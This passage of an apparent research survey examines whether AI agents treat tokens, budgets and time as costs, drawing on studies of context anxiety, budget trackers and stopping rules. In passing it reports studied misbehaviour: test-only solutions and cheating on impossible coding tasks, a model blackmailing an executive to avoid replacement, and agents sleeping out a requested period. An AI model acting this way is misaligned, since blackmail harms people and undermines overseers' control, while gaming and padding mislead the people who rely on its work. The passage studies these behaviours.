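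The reply works better for the Tower of Hanoi than for checker jumping, another of the four puzzles, in which the solver swaps two rows of n checkers. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so swapping two rows of 10 takes 120 moves, and the answer easily fits within 64,000 tokens. Shorter reasoning on such a puzzle needs another explanation. It might still be sensible, since Wan and colleagues' "rational abandonment" also gives no tokens to questions with too little chance of success. Evidence for imitation would have to show models cutting their reasoning short on puzzles that they could solve and whose answers would fit. Igbinedion and colleagues claimed to have found such cases, so it matters a great deal whether the worry was justified.

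### The "desperate" vector

Statements in a model's reasoning are weak evidence of what drives its behaviour, so Anthropic looked inside the model. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues published an analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 based on 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. They fed the stories back in, recorded the model's internal activations, and averaged them from the fiftieth token of each story onwards. The vector for an emotion e is:

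vₑ = (average activation for e) − (average activation across all emotions)

They then removed components that also varied in emotionally neutral text. This left a direction in the model's activations whose strength can be measured at any token. The "desperate" vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely.

Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a long coding session in which this vector rose when the model noticed how quickly it was using its token budget. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* quotes the model's reasoning at that point: "I need to be efficient. Let me continue with the remaining tasks." In this example, the model kept working and tried to use fewer tokens.

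The "desperate" vector also responds to failure. In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than any legitimate method allowed. The vector's activation started low, rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered a solution that would work only on the test data, and fell once that solution passed. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vector influences behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations or subtracting it while the model runs. On a set of impossible coding tasks, adding "desperate" increased cheating and adding "calm" reduced it.

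In a similar test, an early, unreleased version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, while steering it the other way reduced the rate to 0%.

The emotion vectors come from pretraining, and later training changes how strongly they activate, which is roughly what the imitation view requires. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector, the model sometimes cheated more while its reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A detector of written worry, like the one in the MIT study, would miss such cases.

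These results don't show that the model feels effort, and Anthropic says they don't show whether it feels anything. Desperation is also different from effort. Sofroniew and colleagues expect models to represent fatigue too, but they didn't study it. They found no persistent internal state that would build up over a run as tiredness does. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current text, though the model can attend to earlier tokens.

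Goldenberg and Gross go further and argue that a vector like this is a learned concept. In people, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, whereas the model runs the same fixed computation for each token and only its output changes. This is a good objection to calling the vectors emotions, but it weakens the imitation view less, because that view requires only a learned concept of desperation that makes the model act as desperate people do.

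The larger gap is that the steering experiments don't show whether the natural rise in "desperate" during the coding session affected the agent's behaviour. They show only that artificially strengthening the vector changes behaviour. A researcher could test the effect of the natural rise by suppressing "desperate" as the budget runs down and checking whether the agent still hurries.

### Learning to finish before the limit

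Training on limited contexts could teach a model to finish early even without imitating human text. Suppose an agent in training has an answer that is 60% likely to be right. More work would raise that to 80%, but there is a 30% chance that the run hits its context limit first and scores zero. Continuing therefore succeeds 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8), which is less than 60%, so the agent should submit now. If people later run the agent in a context window large enough to remove that risk, continuing would be better, but an agent that has kept its habit from training will still submit too soon.

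Tests of current models give this explanation some support. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, November 2026) tested four models that decided for themselves when to summarise their history. The researchers normally told the models to consider summarising only once 85% of the space was full. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 typically made its first summary after using only 29% of a 128,000-token budget, and Claude Opus 5.5 after using only 16%. At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower than when the harness did the summarising.

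Devoto and colleagues point out that Kimi K3's training penalised overly long runs, which may have taught it to save tokens even when it has plenty. They don't know how the developers trained the other models. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, when they did warn the models that space was running out, Opus 5.5 mostly wrapped up and answered, while the other three mostly made room and carried on. All four were trained on a great deal of human writing about deadlines, so the difference probably comes from later training.

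Cognition's remedy can't show whether Sonnet 4.5 was imitating human responses to scarcity. The model stopped hurrying when only the displayed window had changed, which counts against a habit tied only to the length of the history. But a model could equally have learned in training to finish when little of its displayed window remains. Imitation and this learned habit both predict that a false limit will make the model hurry.

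An experiment could test whether agents learn to finish early when tokens run low from training on token limits or from human text. It would train two copies of the same pretrained model on the same tasks. The first copy would be shown a running count of its remaining tokens and score zero whenever it ran out. The second would be shown no count and have more tokens than it could use. Both would then work on new tasks with plenty of tokens actually available, while a displayed count fell towards zero. Only the first copy should finish early if the habit comes from training on limits, but both should if it comes from human text.

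The count should come without any request to hurry, to rule out simple obedience. The comparison runs should contain an unrelated message of the same length, because Nabi and colleagues found that adding a neutral sentence to the prompt raised the share of bugs fixed by 7 percentage points. It would also help to mention a shortage that can't affect the agent, such as an office that closes in ten minutes. People in that office would hurry, but neither copy's training on the tasks would have given it a reason to.

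## Whether agents respond to budgets and prices

If tokens are an effort cost for an agent, it should use fewer of them when they become more expensive. The four views differ on whether it will. If computation is the agent's effort cost, stating a higher price should be enough to make the agent skip more of its least useful work. If only training can make effort costly, a stated price should affect only models that learned in training to act on such figures. On the opportunity-cost view, an agent with a single task should not respond unless the tokens it saves could help with another part of that task. If agents imitate human responses to scarcity, the wording of a message should matter more than the amount in it.

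Most experiments have used budgets instead of prices. A price gives an agent a reason to save every token, whereas a budget gives it a reason to save only if it might run out, and even then it gains nothing by leaving tokens unused.

### A counter that changed nothing

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, with a budget of 50,000 tokens per issue. The model worked in mini-swe-agent, a harness that provides only a command line. The prompt included a count of the tokens used and remaining, and a warning that exceeding the budget would end the run and fail the task.

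In over 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent mentioned the budget. Success rates, average spending and numbers of turns hardly changed. Ramp then told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens, which amounts to a stated price, and again saw no change. It also added a tool for requesting more budget, which the agent never used in more than 5,000 turns.

A model can respond to a figure without mentioning it, so the models' silence is only weak evidence that they ignored it. Their unchanged spending is better evidence, but Ramp doesn't publish the amounts spent or how steeply the score fell, so the models may have responded slightly. Ramp suggests that training had never rewarded these models for being frugal, which fits the training view.

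Ramp next had the agent choose between more budget and stopping work when it reached its limit. The agent took more budget 97% of the time when that was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt listed the two options neutrally. The agent gave up nothing by taking more budget, and stopping meant failing, so by the common rule it should have accepted every time. Neither rate therefore shows that it was careless about cost. The 18-point gap is more informative, because the two prompts offered the same choice and differed only in presentation.

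### Handing the decision to another model

Ramp's remedy was a separate model, the controller, which decides whether a run that has reached its limit should get more tokens. It receives the task and a snapshot of the work, including the files changed and the tests and commands run. The controller scores 1 for approving a run that then succeeds, 0 for approving one that fails, and ½ for any denial. It should therefore approve when the run's probability of success is above ½. This is Davidov and colleagues' rule for abstaining with r set to 0.5, applied once at the limit.

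Six models judged 100 runs, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens. The last column follows from the other two.

| Controller | Correct when approving was right | Correct when denying was right | Share of runs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 62% | 50% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 40% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 48% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 52% | 53% |
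| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 62% | 55% |

Four of the six controllers approved slightly more than half the runs. Ramp writes that they approved in almost every case, but a controller that did so would be right about almost all the runs worth continuing and almost none of the others, and Ramp's own figures don't show that pattern. The four controllers had trouble telling which runs were worth continuing. Their overall accuracy was 49–67%, and guessing would give 50%.

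When Ramp told the controllers each run's probability of success, all six made the right decision every time. Comparing a given number with ½ is easy, so the perfect scores mainly show that the models could apply the rule but couldn't estimate the probability themselves. When the prompt included wrong advice from "a colleague", the accuracy of four of the six fell to between 6% and 20%.

Ramp sells spend-management software, so it has a financial interest in its conclusion that companies should control spending from outside the agent. Its controllers support that conclusion only weakly, because most of them did little better than chance without the probabilities.

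### A budget with advice on how to use it

Liu, Wang and colleagues had more success with a displayed budget in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025). They limited how many searches an agent could make and how many web pages it could open. Their Budget Tracker shows both counts after every tool result, and it includes instructions at the start for acting on them. With at least 70% of the budget left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once. Between 30% and 70%, it should send two or three more precise ones, and between 10% and 30%, only one. Below 10%, it should use a tool only if essential and, if still unsure, admit that it has no answer.

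Liu and colleagues tested the tracker on BrowseComp, a set of questions that take persistent searching, with a limit of 100 calls per tool. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 14.0%. They also tested it on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash and a limit on command-line calls. The table shows the average number of calls and cost per task.

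| Task and model | Limit | Tracker | Success | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | No | 10.3% | 8.5 | 5.2¢ |
| | 10 per tool | Yes | 12.8% | 9.6 | 6.8¢ |
| | 100 per tool | No | 12.6% | 15.6 | 9.9¢ |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | No | 36.8% | 46.0 | 18.5¢ |
| | 50 | Yes | 55.4% | 45.7 | 18.9¢ |
| | 70 | No | 63.0% | 53.6 | 21.6¢ |
| | 70 | Yes | 70.0% | 55.1 | 23.3¢ |

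Liu and colleagues emphasise that on BrowseComp, the agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 did as well as the plain agent with a limit of 100 and cost 31% less. But when both agents had a limit of 10, the one with the tracker cost 31% more. In the coding test with 50 calls, success rose by 18.6 percentage points at almost the same cost.

The tracker mainly changed how the agents used their calls. Raising the coding limit from 50 to 70 added 9.4 calls per task with the tracker and 7.6 without it, so the number of calls responded only slightly more to the limit when it was displayed. The large gain at 50 calls probably came from runs that would otherwise have hit the limit before submitting a repair. An agent can have a good reason to avoid that even if effort has no cost for it.

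Liu and colleagues' larger system, BATS, adds planning and checking. The agent keeps a checklist of leads. When it proposes an answer, it checks the answer against each condition in the question and considers the remaining budget. It can then accept the answer, continue, or abandon this line of search for another. If it abandons a lead because the remaining calls would be more useful elsewhere, it is responding to opportunity cost within a single task, though it does so because it is instructed to.

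In BATS, the budget works as an allowance to use up. After accepting an answer, the system keeps making fresh attempts until a budget runs out, and then picks the best answer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro it reached 24.6% on BrowseComp, about twice the plain agent's score under the same limits, but each question cost about $1.10, compared with the plain agent's 10 cents. Liu and colleagues also compared BATS with a majority vote over repeated runs of the plain agent, and BATS was more accurate at similar or lower cost.

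### Why one counter helped and the other did not

The difference between searching the web and writing code can't fully explain the different results, because Liu and colleagues' coding test used the same benchmark and harness as Ramp's. The two coding tests differed in the model, in the advice that came with the figure, and in whether the limit counted calls or tokens.

The unit could matter because an agent knows that its next call will use one call, but has to guess how many tokens it will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such guesses. They recorded runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, in four environments. They replayed each run up to successive turns and asked the model how much more budget it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated how much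 more they would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that went on to fail, they still mostly considered success possible after using 60% of the budget.

An agent that always estimates that it is nearly finished has little reason to react to a counter, which may be why Ramp's agents never requested more tokens. Training can improve these estimates. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples, its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed within its budget rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But even after further training by reinforcement learning, the amount a run actually used fell within the model's predicted range only 47% of the time.

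The advice is at least as plausible an explanation. Ramp told its agent what would happen if it ran out of budget, whereas Liu and colleagues told theirs what to do at each budget level. Some of that advice might have helped even without figures, since the neutral sentence in Nabi and colleagues' tests produced as large a gain as the tracker did with a limit of 70 calls. The gain of 18.6 points with a limit of 50 calls is harder to explain this way. Giving Ramp's agent similar advice, or giving Liu and colleagues' agent only a count, would show how much the advice contributes.

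### Working for a set time

Time is another possible cost, and agents differ greatly in how well they keep to a requested working time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) tested three agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from science questions to automated research. Each agent did every task three times, with an instruction to work on it "for a full" stated period. The longest period was typically 16 times the shortest. The agents could check a clock, but nothing forced them to stop at the requested time.

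| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical error | Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.9-fold | 1.9-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.8-fold | 5.0-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.2-fold | 12.1-fold |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, not as long as it was asked to take. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requested times and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It followed the requested time more closely on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable and Astra in each other's harnesses and still found a large gap between them, so most of the difference between agents comes from the model. They suggest that training on instructions about duration could teach a model to work for the requested time, but they didn't test that.

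Agents that kept to the requested time weren't always working. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that simply waits. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work. Requesting more time usually didn't raise the score, which was the same for the longest and shortest requests on nearly two-thirds of tasks and higher for the longest on only about a quarter.

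It is hard to see time as a cost to Astra when it sleeps until the requested period is over. It could have reported that it was finished, but it treated the duration as part of the assignment. Sleeping uses almost no tokens, but choosing it would be convincing evidence that computation is costly to Astra only if Astra had something useful left to do, and on most tasks extra time didn't raise the score. The instruction also asked for the full period, so we can't tell from these runs how an agent would treat time if it were free to finish early.

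The agents don't seem to have a sense of time that could make a long run feel burdensome. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them how long a finished run had taken, the agents relied on timestamps and other clues in the transcript. Sol was typically off by 7% with those clues, and by a factor of more than five after the researchers removed them.

### Countdowns supplied by the provider

Ramp had to add a counter to the prompt, but some models receive one from their provider. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists four such models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5), which get their total context size at the start and the remaining amount after each tool call. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic wrote that it trained Claude to use this information precisely, "persisting in the task until the very end". Sonnet 4.5 still became the best-known case of context anxiety,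 so training a model to use a countdown doesn't guarantee that it will respond as intended.

Newer models, including Opus 5.5 and the Fable series, don't receive these messages. Developers can instead give them an optional budget of at least 20,000 tokens, described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*. The model sees a running countdown, which should help it set priorities and finish in an orderly way, but it can exceed the budget. A separate limit on the length of each response is strictly enforced. A task budget also differs from a reasoning effort setting, which users adjust to make a model compute more or less. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* describes that setting as more like a fixed multiplier than a budget.

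The countdown subtracts the text the model writes and the new results it receives, but not the history it rereads, so it doesn't measure price. In the 40-turn run from the earlier cost example, it would fall by about 200,000 tokens while the model read 4.7 million. An agent could therefore pace itself perfectly by the countdown without accounting for the fact that long histories make later turns more expensive.

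Anthropic doesn't publish measurements of how much these budgets change usage. The best evidence that they have an effect is a June 2026 warning to developers that a model given far too small a budget might refuse the task, drastically reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. The warning was a provider's description of its own product, not an experimental result, and the current page no longer includes it. If it was accurate, these models responded to a displayed number in a way that Ramp's agents did not, which would fit the training view.

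### Varying the price

Ding and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B factual questions that it could answer from memory or look up first. Looking something up multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a stated factor, which they varied between 0.1 and 0.65. With reasoning off, the model looked up 98% of the answers regardless of the factor. With reasoning on, it looked up 61%, and the factor had a weak effect. The effect was much stronger when the prompt also gave an estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly from memory.

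Reasoning mattered just as much in the box task. With reasoning off, the model followed the best policy in 20% of puzzles, down from 94%, even when the prompt gave the probabilities. A stated price therefore seems to affect this model mainly when it does the calculation, unlike a cost that it would feel automatically.

*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested a wider range of prices. In its simplest game, the agent watches a sequence of 60 coloured balls. It can pay to keep a colour, and then earns a point for that ball and for every later one of the same colour. A few colours are common and the rest are rare, so the agent does better if it waits until a colour has come up again before buying it. Another version replaces each colour with a type of mathematics problem, which the agent has to write code to claim. Wang and Xu raised the price of a purchase from 0 to 24 points while keeping the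 sequences and the maximum number of purchases fixed.

Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the price in the ball task but hardly at all in the coding task. It bought a new colour at first sight 14–35% of the time when purchases were free and 1–6% of the time when they cost 24 points, depending on how many colours it could keep. In the coding task, it claimed new problem types at first sight 85–100% of the time, whatever the price.

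Even with the balls, the price didn't always stop the agent from buying. When it could make only one purchase, it made one in every session, even at a price of 24 points, when the purchase earned it about 13.5 points and buying nothing would have been better. It did choose more carefully at that price, since it had earned only 10.6 points when the purchase was free. The Budget Tracker had a similar effect, changing how agents used their calls more than how many they made.

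Wang and Xu varied the price only for Haiku, but three other models, tested with free purchases, also became hastier when they had to write code. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most patient of the three, but even it bought everything as soon as it saw it once it had to build complete working scripts. Training on the ball game taught a Qwen model to wait but didn't improve its choices about scripts. If effort cost comes from training, a cost learned in one setting may not carry over to another.

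These prices were in points, and an agent that ignored them lost part of its score. To test whether tokens are an effort cost, researchers would have to price the tokens themselves. They would give an agent the same bugs and the same generous limit each time, and change only the stated price of a token relative to the value of a repair. The failing-test example indicates how large a response to expect. These are the best stopping points in that example when only the price changes.

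| Price of an attempt | Give up after | Average attempts per bug |
|---|---|---|
| 2¢ | 58 failures | 14.8 |
| 20¢ | 35 failures | 12.3 |
| 40¢ | 25 failures | 10.9 |
| 80¢ | 8 failures | 5.9 |

Doubling the price from 20 to 40 cents should reduce average spending by only about 12%, because most repairs succeed before the agent would stop at either price. A small experiment could easily miss that effect, even with an ideal agent. A fortyfold increase, from 2 to 80 cents, should reduce spending by 60%. Researchers therefore need to test a wide range of prices. They should also look separately at the bugs that the agent never fixes, because those show most clearly where it stops.

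Half the runs should also state the chance of success, since Ding and colleagues' model needed such estimates before it responded well to a price. Other runs should mention a price that no longer applies, such as what the provider charged last year. If an agent economised just as much in those runs, it would be responding to the mention of a price and not to the actual cost of its tokens.

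## Whether agents stop when more work is worth little

Cost-benefit models of quitting predict that agents respond both to the price of continuing and to the gain from more work, and stop when that gain is too small. An agent can err by quitting too early or by persisting when more work won't help. Both errors are hard to detect in a single run, because it shows only what happened after the decision the agent made.

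### Runs that stopped and runs that went on

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, addressed this problem by comparing runs. They used two benchmarks in which agents work for hours and make a series of attempts that a program can grade. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program or training a model, with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The study covers 665 AutoLab runs by seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks with a limit of 20 hours, and its public records cover 1,517 runs by nine models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. Most of the FrontierSWE results below come from the 724 runs with a complete record of grades. Both benchmarks keep the best grade so far, so further work can't lower a run's score.

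Each model attempted each task several times. Zheng and colleagues compared only runs by the same model on the same task at the same elapsed time, to within 2.5% of the budget. Suppose three such runs have used 40% of the budget and have scores of 50, 60 and 75 out of 100. The model's ability, the task's difficulty and the time spent can't explain the differences, because all three runs share them. If lower-scoring runs in such comparisons then tend to gain more than higher-scoring ones, a run's score helps predict how much further work would raise it.

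On AutoLab, the agent ended 66% of runs, after using a median of 32% of the budget. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically used 21% of the budget, while GLM-5.2 typically used all of it. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the limit, at a median of 53% of the way to it. The records don't show why these runs ended, but 98.5% of them had a graded submission in their final 5%, which suggests that the agent submitted its work and stopped.

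To estimate what the agents gave up by stopping, Zheng and colleagues looked for runs by the same model on the same task that were still working and within 5 points of the stopped run when it stopped. By the deadline, those runs had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. With stricter matching, the gains on AutoLab were 4.7 to 8.4 points.

Whether these stops count as quitting early depends on what the time costs the operator. Benchmark scores don't fall when an agent uses more time within the budget, so an agent that cared only about its score should have continued. An operator who pays for the time might prefer that it stop. The median AutoLab stop left 68% of the budget unused. If the comparable runs used all of that remaining budget, they gained only about 7 points per full budget, but they may have used less, which would make the rate higher.

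The comparison also can't rule out that the agents that stopped had run out of ideas while the others had not. A better test would make an agent continue after it tries to stop. Zheng and colleagues cite one from another benchmark, Infrathon, whose harness prompted agents to keep working after they had declared themselves finished. Scores rose by 7–25%, but in only three selected runs. *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks whose harness doesn't let agents stop early, offers broader but less direct evidence. Zheng and colleagues calculated from its published averages that 31–43% of the gains models made between hours 2 and 12 came after hour 6. Those last six hours are 60% of the period, so progress slowed but was still substantial. The averages don't show how much of the later progress came from agents that had tried to stop.

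### Stopping after handing in work

Zheng and colleagues found that when the time since a run's last improvement doubled, its odds of stopping fell by about 41% on AutoLab and 35% on FrontierSWE. If agents stopped when they were no longer making gains, those odds should have risen.

Recent improvement predicted stopping because agents tend to stop right after submitting work, and submissions often improve the score. This link disappeared once Zheng and colleagues accounted for the time since the last submission. The final submission set a new best score in only 26% of cases on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the same runs' other submissions.

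In the main analysis, the current score didn't predict stopping either. But when Zheng and colleagues compared individual submissions, AutoLab agents were 1.3 percentage points more likely to stop for every 10 points of earlier score. On FrontierSWE, agents were 7.2 percentage points more likely to stop immediately after a submission that took the run past the median final score of other models. AutoLab showed no clear effect of this kind. Some agents may therefore stop when a score looks good enough, though submitting work predicts their stops more consistently.

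The agents' last messages on AutoLab support the same conclusion. In about 87% of them, the agent said the work was complete, and in only 3% did it mention the time. In about a quarter, the agent said that the result was optimal or that returns were diminishing. Other runs of the same model later overtook 24% of these runs, compared with 46% of the runs in which the agent claimed completion in other words. Claims of optimality or diminishing returns were therefore somewhat informative about whether a better result was possible, but not reliable.

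In about 11% of the stops, the agent announced its next step and then ended its turn, wrote a tool call as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. A harness that treats a turn without a tool call as the end of the run will record these stops as quitting, even though the agent hadn't decided to quit.

### How much a run has left to gain

Zheng and colleagues separate the chance of another improvement from its likely size. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement multiplied the odds of a new best in the next step by 0.74 on FrontierSWE and 0.92 on AutoLab, though the AutoLab effect was weak enough that it could be random variation. A longer time since the last improvement didn't predict that the next one would be smaller.

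The size of an improvement depended on headroom, which is how far a run's best score is below the level that other runs reach on the task. Compared with another run in the same position, a run with 10 more points of headroom made an improvement that was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab, where the average improvement was 14.2 points, and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE, where the average was 9.9. For example, two runs of GLM-5.2 on the same task had each gone without improving for about 10% of the budget. The run at 65 points then gained 22.7 more, and the run at 91 gained 1.0.

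Their stopping model puts these two quantities together. Let x be the time since the last improvement, g the headroom and c the cost of a step. At step k, the net gain from one more step is:

πₖ(x) × μ(g) − c

πₖ(x) is the chance of a new best score, and μ(g) is its expected size. The model assumes that the chance never rises as the run gets older or the stall longer, and that the expected size never falls as headroom grows. If the net gain is positive, the agent should continue. If the net gain would be zero or negative even for a run that had just improved, the agent should stop, because headroom can't grow and the chance can't rise above that run's level. Between these two cases, either choice could be right, because an improvement would end the stall and make another more likely.

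Suppose each step deducts 0.5 points, and the chance of a new best is 12% just after an improvement and 10% after a stall.

| Headroom | Expected size of improvement | Expected gain, just improved | Expected gain, stalled | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 20 points | 2.40 | 2.00 | Continue in both cases |
| 7 points | 4.5 points | 0.54 | 0.45 | The stall may matter |
| 4 points | 3 points | 0.36 | 0.30 | Stop in both cases |

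Zheng and colleagues estimated these values from the recorded runs and looked one step ahead. The stall made no difference to the decision at 80% of steps on AutoLab and 72% on FrontierSWE, so a programmer who gives up on a run because it has stalled is often using the less important of the two signals.

### Restarting after a quit or a stall

The benchmarks had graded the intermediate work, so Zheng and colleagues could replay the runs under different rules. When a rule stopped a run early, they used the run's best score up to that point. When a rule called for a restart, they continued with another recorded run of the same model on the same task. Each comparison is in points out of 100.

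| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart when the agent quits | A single run with the same budget | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Also restart after a stall of 20% of the budget | Restarting only after quits | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Switch when recent gains fall below a fresh run's expected rate | Best simple rule with the same working time | −3.5 to −5.4 | −2.5 to −12.1 |
| Stop when headroom makes the expected gain too small, and restart after quits | Best simple rule with the same working time (half a budget) | +5.9 | +5.4 |

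Restarting after a quit helps because it uses time the agent left unused, which was 26% of a task budget on AutoLab and 20% on FrontierSWE. These restarts gain about 17 points per full budget of added time, so they are worthwhile only if that much time is worth less than 17 points. Restarting after a stall discards work that could still have improved the result. Even after an AutoLab run had spent 30% of its budget without improving, continuing it gained 6.2 points more than giving the same time to a fresh run.

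The headroom rule takes the 75th percentile of other models' final scores as its reference level, looks up how much those models' runs gained from a similar position, and stops the run if the expected gain per unit of time is below a set threshold. When Zheng and colleagues replaced headroom with the length of the stall in this rule, its advantage shrank from 5.9 to 2.6 points on AutoLab and from 5.4 to 1.2 on FrontierSWE.

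The third rule in the table is based on Charnov's marginal value theorem. Its poor result is weak evidence against the theorem, because two of the assumptions don't hold here. An animal keeps the food from every patch, whereas these benchmarks count only the best attempt. If a run has reached 70 points and is gaining one point an hour, a fresh run that makes 50 points in its first hour looks far more productive but adds nothing to the final score. Gains also come in jumps, so the recent rate of gain is a poor guide to future gains.

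The replays also show that the two errors can occur on the same tasks. On AutoLab, the headroom rule added 14.2 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which typically used 95% of its budget, but at most 1.7 for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Restarting agents after they quit helped GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro most, by 13.4 and 7.3 points. DeepSeek's main problem seems to be continuing when little is left to gain, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini seem mostly to stop too soon.

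A replay can't show how an agent would respond to a rule. It assumes that a restarted agent would behave the same with less time left, which is plausible because agents checked the clock in only 10% of AutoLab runs. It also leaves out the overhead of setting up a restart and of grading. A replayed episode ends when no recorded runs remain, which happened more often under the stall rule. But when Zheng and colleagues allowed five recorded runs on FrontierSWE instead of three, the stall rule still lost about 10 points. The largest gap is that a replay can't show what an agent that stopped would have done next if the harness had refused the stop.

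### Working on after a correct repair

AutoLab's tasks have no obvious end, since a program can nearly always be made a little faster. Agents also often keep working after they have fixed a bug, when the task does have an end. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) tested five models on sets of software issues from the SWE-bench family. They saved the code after every step and later checked each version against the benchmark's official tests, which the agents never saw.

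Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct repair by step 9 and worked for another 10 steps, while GPT-6 Luna worked for another 6. In the main tests, which used two smaller models, a median of 35–60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct repair. Agents spent most of those steps running tests and rereading code. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct repair, later edits broke it and the agent submitted a wrong one.

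The agent has no confirmation that its repair is correct, so continuing to work isn't necessarily fruitless persistence. Cim and colleagues report that the first edit was already right in 82% of the Qwen3-Coder runs that ever reached a correct repair on SWE-bench Verified. Most runs never reached one, so their figures imply that the first edit was right in only about 36% of all runs. The last column below gives the same calculation for each of the main tests.

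| Model and benchmark | Steps after first correct repair (median) | Runs solved | Runs solved if the agent had submitted its first edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 35% | 44% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 37% | 22% | 16% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 60% | 56% | 41% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 54% | 48% | 25% |

Some of those first edits may have been deliberately partial, so the last column may understate what a careful first attempt could achieve. Continuing after the first edit still clearly helped. If a repair is worth $10, the extra 8 percentage points for Qwen3-Coder on Verified are worth about 80 cents a run, so the additional work is worth doing if it costs less than that. The lag is therefore an upper limit on waste, and an agent would have to recognise correct repairs perfectly to avoid all of it.

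### Recognising failure late

Fruitless persistence is easier to identify when a run is going to fail and the agent has enough information to know it. Lin and colleagues tested this in June 2026 by having models forecast the remaining budget of their own recorded runs. The four settings were a box-pushing puzzle, questions requiring web searches, software issues and a simulated warehouse business.

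The models also underestimated the remaining cost, and their forecasts for failing runs became clearly pessimistic only in the last 20% of the run. At least on the box puzzle, signs of failure were available earlier, because the small model that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned learned to predict success accurately there. On other tasks, late warnings could be reasonable if the signs of failure also came late.

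The overestimates that Igbinedion and colleagues found among worried models don't contradict these underestimates, because they were counts of tokens already written, not forecasts.

Lin and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a harness stopped each run as soon as the model called the task impossible. Across the four settings, this would save 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs but lower success rates by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. The table gives the savings for all settings together and for software issues alone.

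| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs, all settings | Tokens saved on failed runs, software issues | Failed software runs that the model called impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 20% | 12 of 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 29% | 7 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 45% | 8 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 51% | 12 of 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 7% | 5 of 40 |

Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and half of them fail. Stopping early would save 64% of the cost of the failures, or $32, but lose 4.2 successes, which at $10 each are worth $42. Almost all the false alarms (545 of 562) came from the warehouse, though, where the experimenters assigned each run a cash target and resource limits after recording it. On software issues, the five models raised no false alarms in 2,560 forecasts, so stopping when they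 predicted failure would have saved tokens without losing any repairs.

In 44 of the 125 failed software runs, the model would at some point have called the task impossible if asked, but as an agent it kept working. This resembles Davidov and colleagues' finding that a model's activations held information about its prospects that the model didn't use. The comparison is imperfect because the forecasts were about finishing within a token limit, which the agent didn't have during the original run.

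### Tasks that an agent should decline

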